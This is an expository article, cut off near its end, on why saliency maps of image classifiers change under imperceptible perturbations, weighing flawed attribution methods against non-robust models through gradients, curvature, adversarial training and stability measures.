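# Whether fragile saliency maps reveal flawed attribution methods or non-robust models

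## Saliency maps, their fragility and the two explanations of it

A saliency map is a picture or list of scores showing how much each feature of an input, such as a pixel, matters to a model's output. For an image classifier, it is usually a heatmap the size of the image, brighter where pixels matter more. An attribution method is the procedure that computes the map from a model and an input. Developers use these maps to debug models, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a diagnostic network to its result. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that an imperceptible change to an image can rearrange the map without changing the predicted label. Researchers still disagree about whether the fault lies with the attribution methods or with the models.

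### From a classifier to a saliency map

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values $x$ and computes a raw score, or logit, $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ (such as "gazelle" or "trailer truck"). The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logits because the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

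Their way of computing a saliency map starts from the easy case of a linear model, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$. Here the weight $w_i$ is exactly the amount by which the score changes per unit of pixel $i$, so its size is a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to any one image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it well:

$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + \nabla S_c(x_0)^\top (x - x_0)$$

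The weights of this approximation, $\nabla S_c(x_0)$, are the input gradient, which is the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel value. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The result is the simplest saliency map, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. A high value marks a pixel where a tiny change would change the logit a lot.

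The word "tiny" matters, because the gradient describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the trouble with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x, 0)$. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no importance at all, although $f$ would be 0 instead of 1 if the input were 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$, for images commonly an all-black picture. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

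$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha, \qquad \gamma(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\, x$$

Here $F$ is the output under study, $\partial_i F$ is its derivative with respect to feature $i$, and $\gamma(\alpha)$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in $f$. In general, the scores of all the features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

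Raw gradient maps also tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the picture that seem irrelevant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked into this by moving an image a very short way in a random direction and plotting the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the model classified every image on the path correctly. The derivatives nonetheless fluctuated sharply. Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that a local average would then be more meaningful than the gradient at any single point, and proposed averaging the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

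$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Judged by eye, SmoothGrad's maps were best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and they changed little beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are closely related to the plain input gradient. The three methods differ mainly in where they take gradients. The plain input gradient is taken at the image itself, integrated gradients uses points along a path leading to the image, and SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of it.

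### Measuring fragility

The plot in *SmoothGrad* followed a random step. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted to know how far a map could move if someone chose the step in order to move it. They call an interpretation fragile if, for a given image, it is possible to produce a second image that looks the same and gets the same label, yet has a substantially different map. Written as an optimisation problem, the search for such an image is

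$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x)$$

Here $I$ is the saliency map, $D$ is some measure of the difference between two maps, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value can change. Ghorbani and colleagues rescaled each map so that its scores sum to one, so only shifts of importance between pixels count as a change, not an increase in every score by the same factor.

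For the main test, they randomly drew 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used a pretrained SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier. They tried three attribution methods: the input gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activations with those for a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. They measured how much the perturbation changed each saliency map by the overlap between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after it, and by the rank correlation between the two full maps.

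Even random perturbations changed the maps substantially. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added 8 to or subtracted 8 from every pixel value, about 3 per cent of the usual 0-to-255 range, the average overlap among the top 1,000 pixels fell below 30 per cent for all three methods. Optimised perturbations of the same size changed the maps far more on both measures, while leaving the label unchanged and having little effect on the model's confidence. In one case, the network correctly labelled a picture as a trailer truck before and after the perturbation, but the bright area of the map moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods, but it was still vulnerable. The maps were somewhat more robust on the much smaller pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, which Ghorbani and colleagues had expected because fewer pixels mean fewer small changes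 to add up.

Random noise disrupts the maps less than the overlap figure might suggest. An image for a network like SqueezeNet has a little over 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated rankings would share only about 20 of their top 1,000. An overlap of a few hundred is far above chance. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, although small pockets within them were sensitive. Random noise at this level is therefore a minor problem for someone who wants to know roughly which region the map highlights, but a serious one for someone who wants to interpret individual pixels, and a deliberately chosen perturbation can mislead both.

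That test did not include SmoothGrad. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) ran similar attacks with a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and for flower photographs, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. On most measures, SmoothGrad was steadier than the input gradient or integrated gradients. They also found that a perturbation designed only to disturb the input gradient tended to disturb integrated gradients as well, which is unsurprising because the two methods are closely related.

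Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, steered saliency maps towards chosen targets while keeping all the model's class probabilities, not just its top label, almost constant. Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, show an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19. After an imperceptible perturbation, the model still detects the infection, but the map no longer highlights the same areas, so a physician reading it could look in the wrong place. This fragility persists in newer architectures. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured it in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer and looked for ways to reduce it with little computation.

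### Stable labels and stable gradients

A saliency map can change while the label stays the same because the label depends on which logit is highest, whereas the gradient depends on how steeply a logit rises or falls in each direction. A function's slope can change completely while its value barely changes. For example, a made-up model with a single input could have a logit of $5 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ for the winning class and a logit fixed at 0 for its only rival. The winning logit stays between 4.99 and 5.01, so the label is the same for every input. Its derivative is $10\cos(1000x)$, which swings from $+10$ to $-10$ when $x$ moves by about 0.003.

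Two separate properties are at stake. A model has label robustness at $x$ if the predicted label stays the same under every perturbation up to a stated size:

$$\text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x) \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

It has gradient stability at $x$ if the input gradient stays nearly the same under those perturbations. Wang and colleagues make this precise with a Lipschitz condition, which limits the change in the gradient to a fixed multiple of the change in the input:

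$$\|\nabla S_c(x+\delta) - \nabla S_c(x)\| \le \lambda \|\delta\| \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

A smaller $\lambda$ means a steadier map. The sine example has perfect label robustness but very poor gradient stability. A linear classifier can show the reverse. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so its saliency map never changes, but an image close to the boundary between two classes will still change label after a small perturbation.

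The best-known way to improve label robustness is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $(x,y)$ is an image and its correct label drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. $\mathcal{S}$ is the budget, the set of perturbations that training allows. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce this worst-case loss. In practice, training perturbs each batch of images by several steps of gradient ascent, then updates the model on the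 perturbed images as usual.

A model trained like this is called robust, and one trained on ordinary data is called standard. Robustness is a matter of degree. The best CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 got only 46 per cent of images right against their strongest attacks.

The objective has no term for saliency maps. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) measured how much more stable the maps become anyway when a model's labels are made robust. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they attacked the labels and, separately, the integrated-gradients maps. A standard model classified 0 per cent of the images correctly under attack, and a robust model 92 per cent. The overlap between the 100 most salient pixels before and after an attack on the map rose only from 47 to 63 per cent. On a dataset of flower photographs, accuracy under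 attack rose less, from 0 to 42 per cent, while the overlap among the top 1,000 pixels rose more, from 8 to 56 per cent. The two properties tend to improve together, but a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other.

Chen and colleagues also give a reason why the link can be weak, and it follows from completeness. Suppose the output under study is the loss, the baseline is the original image $x$ and the input is the perturbed image $x'$. Then the integrated gradients add up to the change in the loss:

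$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = L(x') - L(x)$$

Adversarial training keeps the right-hand side small, and with it the sum on the left, but it doesn't directly limit the separate terms. One pixel can contribute a large increase in the loss and another an equally large decrease, and the two cancel. But robust models' gradient maps are sparser than those of standard models and look more like the object in the picture, which also bears on the dispute. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) sets out to explain this difference mathematically.

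### Two explanations

When a standard model's saliency map changes easily, the change alone does not show whether the attribution method or the model is at fault, because nobody has an independent record of which pixels the model depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to evaluate attribution methods by experiment. Every test they could think of mixed up the method's faults with the model's and with side effects of altering the images, so they turned to axioms instead. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise in gradient maps encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes a new metric because the usual tests can make an attribution method look faulty when the defects are in a badly trained network.

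One explanation is that the attribution method is unreliable. People use a saliency map to learn what a prediction depends on. If two images look identical and the model gives them the same label with the same confidence, then presumably the prediction depends on the same things in both. A method that returns two very different maps has picked up something else, perhaps the small-scale fluctuations in the derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues plotted and suspected of being essentially meaningless. On this view, the model may be sound, and the remedy is a better attribution method.

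The other explanation is that the model itself is sensitive to small changes in the input. The input gradient is a well-defined property of the function the network computes, and the method calculates it correctly for both the original and the perturbed image. If the two gradients differ, the function's slope differs between the two images, even if a person can't tell them apart. On this view, which Ghorbani and colleagues favour, an unstable map accurately reflects an unstable model, and the remedy is to train the model differently.

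## The argument that fragile maps report the model correctly

Ghorbani and colleagues added this argument when they revised their paper. In the 2017 version, the caption under three manipulated examples called the new saliency maps "meaningless". The version published at the AAAI conference in 2019 drops that word and adds a passage to the discussion section arguing that the saliency method is "doing what it is supposed to do". The passage assumes that a gradient map is meant to show only the logit's sensitivity at one particular image, and that the method computes this exactly for both the original and manipulated images. On these premises, both maps are correct and the instability is a property of the network.

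### What the map measures, and how exactly

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) supports the first premise, since it too defines a saliency map by infinitesimal changes made to each pixel independently. But Simonyan and colleagues also expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to show where the object was, and they used boxes drawn from their maps to enter a 2013 ImageNet competition for locating objects. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had been trained on the objects' locations while theirs had not. This respectable result means the maps carried some information about whole objects. A derivative at a single point doesn't guarantee this, so reading the map as a picture of what the network relied on assumes more than follows from the definition.

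The claim that the computation is exact holds up well, since backpropagation gives the true derivative apart from rounding. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values, replace negative ones with zero, and have no derivative at zero. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, ignore these points because they make up a vanishingly small part of the input space. The displayed map is less exact than the gradient because software usually takes absolute values, rescales them and clips the brightest pixels. Rescaling can change a pixel's brightness even when its derivative stays the same.

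### From curvature to a changed map

A short calculation links the change in the map to the shape of the function. Each entry of the gradient is itself a function of the image, so it has its own linear approximation near $x$:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x+\delta) \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}(x)\; \delta_j$$

The second derivatives form a square matrix $H$, the Hessian, with one row and one column per input. Putting all the entries together gives the approximation that Ghorbani and colleagues use:

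$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

The Hessian, $H$, measures curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes from place to place. A linear model has no curvature, so its Hessian is zero and its map cannot change. A fragile gradient therefore requires a curved function. $H$ depends only on the network and the image, which supports the step from "both maps are correct" to "the instability belongs to the network". The effect of training also supports this step. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that adversarial training and a penalty on large gradients each improved a normalised measure of curvature by a factor of more than 1,000, although the values varied greatly between images.

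The approximation has a catch for ReLU networks. Their logits consist of linear pieces, so the Hessian of a logit is exactly zero at almost every point, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, point out. Taken literally, $H\delta$ would then predict perfectly stable maps. In fact the slope jumps at the creases between the pieces, and a derivative at one point misses them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore estimate curvature over a step of finite size $h$ in a direction $z$, here for the loss $\ell$:

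$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

Attackers run into the same problem, because a zero Hessian gives them no gradient to guide their search for a perturbation that changes the map. Both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth approximation, during this search. They then tested the perturbed images on the original ReLU networks, so the maps that changed were exact gradients of those networks, not products of the approximation.

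Ghorbani and colleagues also use the Hessian to explain why large images might have more fragile maps than small ones. They take the simplest curved model, $S = g(w^\top x)$, which passes a weighted sum of the pixels through a non-linear function $g$. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, and its Hessian is $g''(w^\top x)\,ww^\top$. The relative change in the saliency of pixel $i$ is then

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top \delta$$

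If no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$, then $w^\top\delta$ is largest when every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, which gives $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the Euclidean length of $w$ does not grow with the number of inputs $d$, since training usually keeps weights small. If that length is 1 and all the weights are the same size, each $|w_i|$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$ and their sum is $\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388.

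The growth depends on how one measures the perturbation. Changing all $d$ inputs by $\epsilon$ makes a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so larger images get longer perturbations. If the Euclidean length were fixed instead, the effect in this model would not grow.

There is a more serious problem with the one-unit model. The right-hand side of the formula is the same for every pixel, so the perturbation makes the whole map brighter or dimmer by one factor and leaves its pattern alone. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale their maps to remove exactly this kind of change, so by their own measure the model's map isn't fragile. Shifting importance from some pixels to others takes at least two units. In an appendix, they look at a network with a layer of such units, $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j^\top x)$, whose gradient is a mixture of several patterns:

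$$\nabla S(x) = \sum_j v_j\, g'(w_j^\top x)\; w_j$$

A perturbation along $w_k$ changes how much the pattern $w_k$ contributes to the mixture, which rearranges the map. The effect still adds up pixel by pixel, so it can grow with the number of inputs.

### A worked example

A function of two inputs is enough to show a correct map that changes completely:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + a \sin(x_2/a), \qquad a = 0.01$$

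Suppose both inputs range from $-1$ to $1$, a change of a few hundredths is too small to see, and the label is "yes" when $f$ is positive. The gradient is $(1, \cos(x_2/a))$. In the table, $x_1$ stays at $1$ and only $x_2$ changes, starting from $0$.

| $x_2$ | Gradient | Shares of importance ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 50%, 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.016 | (1, 0) | 100%, 0% | 1.01 |
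| 0.031 | (1, −1) | 50%, 50% | 1.00 |

All three gradients are correct. At $(1, 0)$, raising either input by 0.001 raises the score by almost exactly 0.001, so the two inputs are equally important for tiny changes. The label is also secure, because the score can be zero only where $x_1$ lies between $-0.01$ and $0.01$. The boundary between "yes" and "no" is therefore about 0.99 away, some sixty times the step that changed the map.

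Yet moving $x_2$ across its whole range changes the score by at most 0.02, while moving $x_1$ across the same range changes it by 2. The original map is a poor guide to what the function depends on because it gives both inputs equal shares. An attacker who shifted all the importance to $x_1$ would have made the map a good guide. The share of $x_1$ also doubles from the first row to the second purely because the map is rescaled, as $f$ depends on $x_1$ in the same way everywhere.

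At the starting point $(1, 0)$, $H\delta$ predicts no change in the gradient. The second derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $-\sin(x_2/a)/a$, which is zero at $x_2 = 0$ but $-100$ at $x_2 = 0.016$. Explaining the actual change requires the average curvature over the step, which is about $-64$. Real networks have ripples too, as the sharply fluctuating derivatives in *SmoothGrad* showed. Smilkov and colleagues remark that typical training gives no reason to expect smooth derivatives.

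### Three meanings of "non-robust"

When Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the changed maps to the fragility of the network, "fragile" could mean that a small perturbation changes the label, the score or the gradient. In the ripple example, only the gradient is unstable. The score can also change while the label and the gradient stay the same, as when a linear score of $10 + 100(x_1 - 1)$ rises from 10 to 12 because $x_1$ goes from 1 to 1.02. Close to a linear classifier's boundary, the label can flip although the score barely changes.

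The argument that fragile maps report the model correctly shows only that the gradient is unstable. It does not show that an attacker can easily change the label, or that the model relies on the wrong things. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also considers the hypothesis that attribution methods fail because of the model, but in its version the problem is that the model may process images in a way too unlike human reasoning. Experiments are needed to determine whether standard models use patterns too faint for people to see, because curvature alone cannot show this.

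In real networks, though, the three kinds of instability are connected. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treated the loss near an image as a quadratic function and bounded the length of the smallest perturbation $r^*$ that changes the label:

$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{\|\nabla \ell\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|\nabla \ell\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is the largest curvature of the loss, and $c$ is how much the loss must rise before the label changes. If $c$ and the length of the gradient are both 1, the guaranteed distance is 1 when the curvature is close to zero and 0.5 when it is 4. This relationship does not apply to the ripple function because its curvature keeps changing sign, so the slope never builds up and a quadratic approximation fails almost immediately.

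They also trained networks with a penalty on changes in the loss gradient over a small step. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 36.3 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for adversarial training. Making the gradient more stable also made the label much more robust. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 94.9 to 81.2 per cent.

### Directions that disturb the map and the prediction

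An attack on a saliency map has to change the map without changing the predicted label, which is easier if the gradient and the score change fastest in different directions. In the one-unit model, both change fastest along $w$. For the model with several units, Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the weight vectors are at right angles to one another. The gradient then changes fastest along a single $w_k$, while the score changes fastest along the gradient itself, which combines all the weight vectors. If 100 units contribute equally, the angle between these two directions is about 84 degrees.

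They measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in a small convolutional network with softplus units and 73 per cent accuracy. The angle is between the gradient of the score and the first right singular vector of the Hessian, the direction in which a small step changes the gradient most. They describe the two as "generally orthogonal" and conclude that this is why a perturbation can change the map without changing the prediction.

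The evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. Ghorbani and colleagues give a histogram of the angles but no average, and its axis runs from 30 to 150 degrees. That spread looks much wider than chance would produce, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions nearly always lie within about 3 degrees of a right angle. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, which makes 30 degrees equivalent to 150, so a histogram centred on 90 degrees would mean little unless the angles clustered tightly around it. For at least some images, the direction that most disturbs the map probably changes the score as well.

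Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured something similar for the loss and got a different result. In CIFAR-10 networks, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43, or about 65 degrees. After extra training on adversarial examples, it rose to 0.90, or about 26 degrees. For random directions, it would be about 0.02.

The two measurements are compatible, because the loss has a source of curvature that the logits lack. Singla and colleagues derived the Hessian of the loss for a ReLU network:

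$$H_\ell = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

The matrix $W$ holds the gradients of all the logits, and $p$ is the list of class probabilities. All of this curvature comes from the softmax. Singla and colleagues prove that when there are many classes and the network is very confident, the curvature is almost entirely in one direction, parallel to the gradient of the loss. Curvature in that direction mainly rescales the map, as in the one-unit model. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they found that including the Hessian in their maps made little difference for confident predictions and a larger one for unconfident predictions.

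For an attack to succeed, the steepest directions do not have to be at right angles. It's enough that some direction changes the gradient a lot and the score very little. Dombrowski and colleagues deal with this case directly by considering only movements along the surface on which the network's output stays constant. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so its direction turns as the surface bends. If $n$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface

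$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest bend and $d$ is the distance along the surface. In the ripple example, the surface is a wavy line. Moving from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.99, 0.016)$ keeps the score at 1.00 and still changes the gradient from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$. The attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues came close to this ideal in practice, as the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

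### Methods that measure more than local sensitivity

Smilkov and colleagues distinguish the plain gradient from methods such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which try to estimate a pixel's global importance. These methods can avoid the ripple altogether. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$ at the original point and $(1, 0.01)$ after the step of 0.016. Both maps accurately describe what the function depends on.

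Real networks are harder. Dombrowski and colleagues managed to steer the maps of six methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network by fixed rules. Differentiating the formula for integrated gradients shows where the change comes from:

$$\Delta\text{IG}_i \approx \delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha + (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \alpha\, (H\delta)_i\, d\alpha$$

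with the derivatives taken at the points $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ along the path. The first term is usually small, because $\delta_i$ is. The second adds up curvature along the whole path, where positive and negative contributions can partly cancel. That may be why Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients harder to attack than the plain gradient.

The argument is much weaker for integrated gradients. The method follows its definition correctly for both images, but so does any fixed procedure. A method that ignored the network and scrambled the pixel values by a formula would also give a "correct" map for each of two similar images, and the difference between those maps would contain no information about the network. The argument works for the plain gradient because anyone can check a derivative by changing one pixel slightly and measuring the change in the logit. With integrated gradients,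 one can check that the scores add up to the right total, but how they are split between pixels depends on the chosen baseline and path. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the split depends on the chosen rules.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they recommend that researchers report choices such as the baseline and the path along with the map. On this account, a difference between two maps is a property of the network as measured with those choices.

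The choice of method can even change which network looks more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared maps for chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning three networks. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, and two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, that combine a late layer's activations with gradients. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps. Its maps from before and after fine-tuning had an average overlap of 0.777, compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the higher overlap of the two, at 0.690 compared with 0.643. The study changed the networks' weights and not the images, so it did not measure fragility in Ghorbani and colleagues' sense, but it shows that a stability score from one method may not carry over to another.

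The network's curvature explains why a plain gradient map changes, but the attribution method determines how much that curvature affects the map. Dombrowski and colleagues call curvature "one important culprit" and made the maps harder to manipulate by smoothing the attribution method without changing the network.

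## Whether near-identical inputs should receive the same explanation

Calling a changed saliency map a fault assumes that the map should have stayed the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, made this assumption an explicit requirement: "similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations". They had in mind changes small enough to leave the prediction almost as it was, since a new prediction may well need a new explanation. Written out, an attribution method $I$ meets this similarity norm at an input $x$ if, for some reasonably small $L$,

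$$\|I(x') - I(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\| \quad \text{whenever } \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

To estimate $L$, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search near $x$ for the input with the largest ratio of map change to input change. They set no threshold for $L$, because a reasonable value depends on what the explanation is for, and only compare methods with one another. For the plain input gradient, requiring near-identical inputs to receive the same explanation means requiring the gradient to be stable among those with the same label.

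In one of their tests, a ResNet gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph of a bull mastiff and 0.7307 after a barely visible perturbation, but the two gradient maps were very different. Methods that alter the input and observe the output, such as LIME, did worse overall than gradient methods. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) points out that this random sampling can produce different explanations for the same input on different runs. That part of LIME's instability clearly comes from the method, since neither the model nor the input has changed.

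### Reasons for the norm

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons why near-identical inputs should receive similar explanations. They argue that an explanation that is valid for one input should stay roughly constant for nearby inputs, and that people can use it to predict the model's behaviour on slightly different inputs only if it holds for those inputs too.

Suppose a clinician has two scans of one patient, taken seconds apart and indistinguishable by eye. The network classifies both as pneumonia with the same confidence, but one saliency map highlights the left lung and the other the right. The clinician wants to know where to look and has no reason to prefer either map. This is a problem even if both maps are exact gradients, so it is sensible to require that a useful explanation be the same for near-identical inputs.

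Concluding that the method is unfaithful requires a further premise about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) states it as the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this holds, a method that explains similar inputs and outputs differently must be misrepresenting the model's reasoning. Otherwise, the changed map may be accurate.

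### The same label from different computations

A decision tree is an easy example of how near-identical inputs can need different explanations. *ExSum* (2022) describes a tree that first checks one feature and sends an input with the value 2.99 down one branch and an otherwise identical input with 3.01 down another. The tree is likely to use quite different features on each branch, so a correct explanation has to differ between the two inputs even if they end up with the same label.

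Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, looked for the same thing in a neural network without using an attribution method. They trained a two-stage model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The first stage selects about 20 per cent of the words, and the second chooses the label from those words alone. Ju and colleagues then replaced words with near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the same label but changed the selection as much as possible. When they changed 10 per cent of the words, they found a version whose selection had no words in common with the original selection for 31.8 per cent of the reviews. This rose to 50.5 per cent when they changed 20 per cent of the words.

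This is good evidence that a shared label is a poor sign of shared reasoning, especially when there are only two labels and two random guesses would match half the time. It is weaker evidence about images, because a reader can see a changed word and the model was built to make hard selections. The model's first stage also reads the whole review before choosing words, so the label depends on more than the selected words. Ju and colleagues also required only the same label, whereas the two bull mastiff pictures had almost the same probability.

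*ExSum* defends the norm by arguing that a model that behaves erratically is harder to understand because its explanations reveal fewer general patterns. That is a reason to want a steadier model, but it doesn't show that the method explained the erratic one incorrectly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether explanations should be stable when the model is not, and answer that it depends on the purpose. An engineer debugging a network may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise. Someone who wants to learn about the disease as well as the network needs the features that the network uses consistently. For that purpose, the explanation may have to be steadier than the model, which means leaving out something true about the network.

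### Comparing the map with the output

Two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike to the model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, show this with a small network trained on two-dimensional points. All the perturbed copies of one point kept its label, but the network's internal activations for some of them resembled those for the other class. They argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, and propose dividing the change in the map by the change in the model. Their relative output stability uses the logits $h$:

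$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{I(x) - I(x')}{I(x)} \right\|}{\max\big(\|h(x) - h(x')\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The maximum is over nearby inputs with the same label, the numerator is divided feature by feature, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. A related measure divides by the change in the internal activations instead. On three tabular datasets of personal data, covering credit, bail and income, SmoothGrad was the most stable method on average by these two measures. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still discusses both measures alongside the original norm.

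Dividing the change in explanation by the change in output reduces the penalty on a method when the logits have moved a lot, but it does not help when a function curves and returns to the same value. The ripple function has the same output at $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.0314)$, but its gradient changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$. The numerator is 2 and the denominator is the arbitrary constant $\epsilon_{\min}$, so the result is 2,000 if that constant is 0.001 and 20,000 if it is 0.0001. The measure therefore gives its worst scores to a correctly computed gradient.

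### Separating the method from a badly trained model

Stability scores depend on the model even for methods that never compute a gradient. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves guarantees for several such methods, and these guarantees depend on how smooth the model's predictions are.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti and colleagues try to remove this dependence on the model. They object to three assumptions behind the usual tests: that the model treats visually or numerically close inputs as similar, that the training data show which inputs it has learned to treat as similar, and that small perturbations leave its output unchanged. In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made the network misclassify about half the copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify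 about 85 per cent. Testers can discard the misclassified copies, but the rest may include images whose logit has dropped almost far enough to change the label.

Their definition therefore limits the change in the logit of the predicted class $y$ as well as the distance between the images:

$$|S_y(\tilde{x}) - S_y(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

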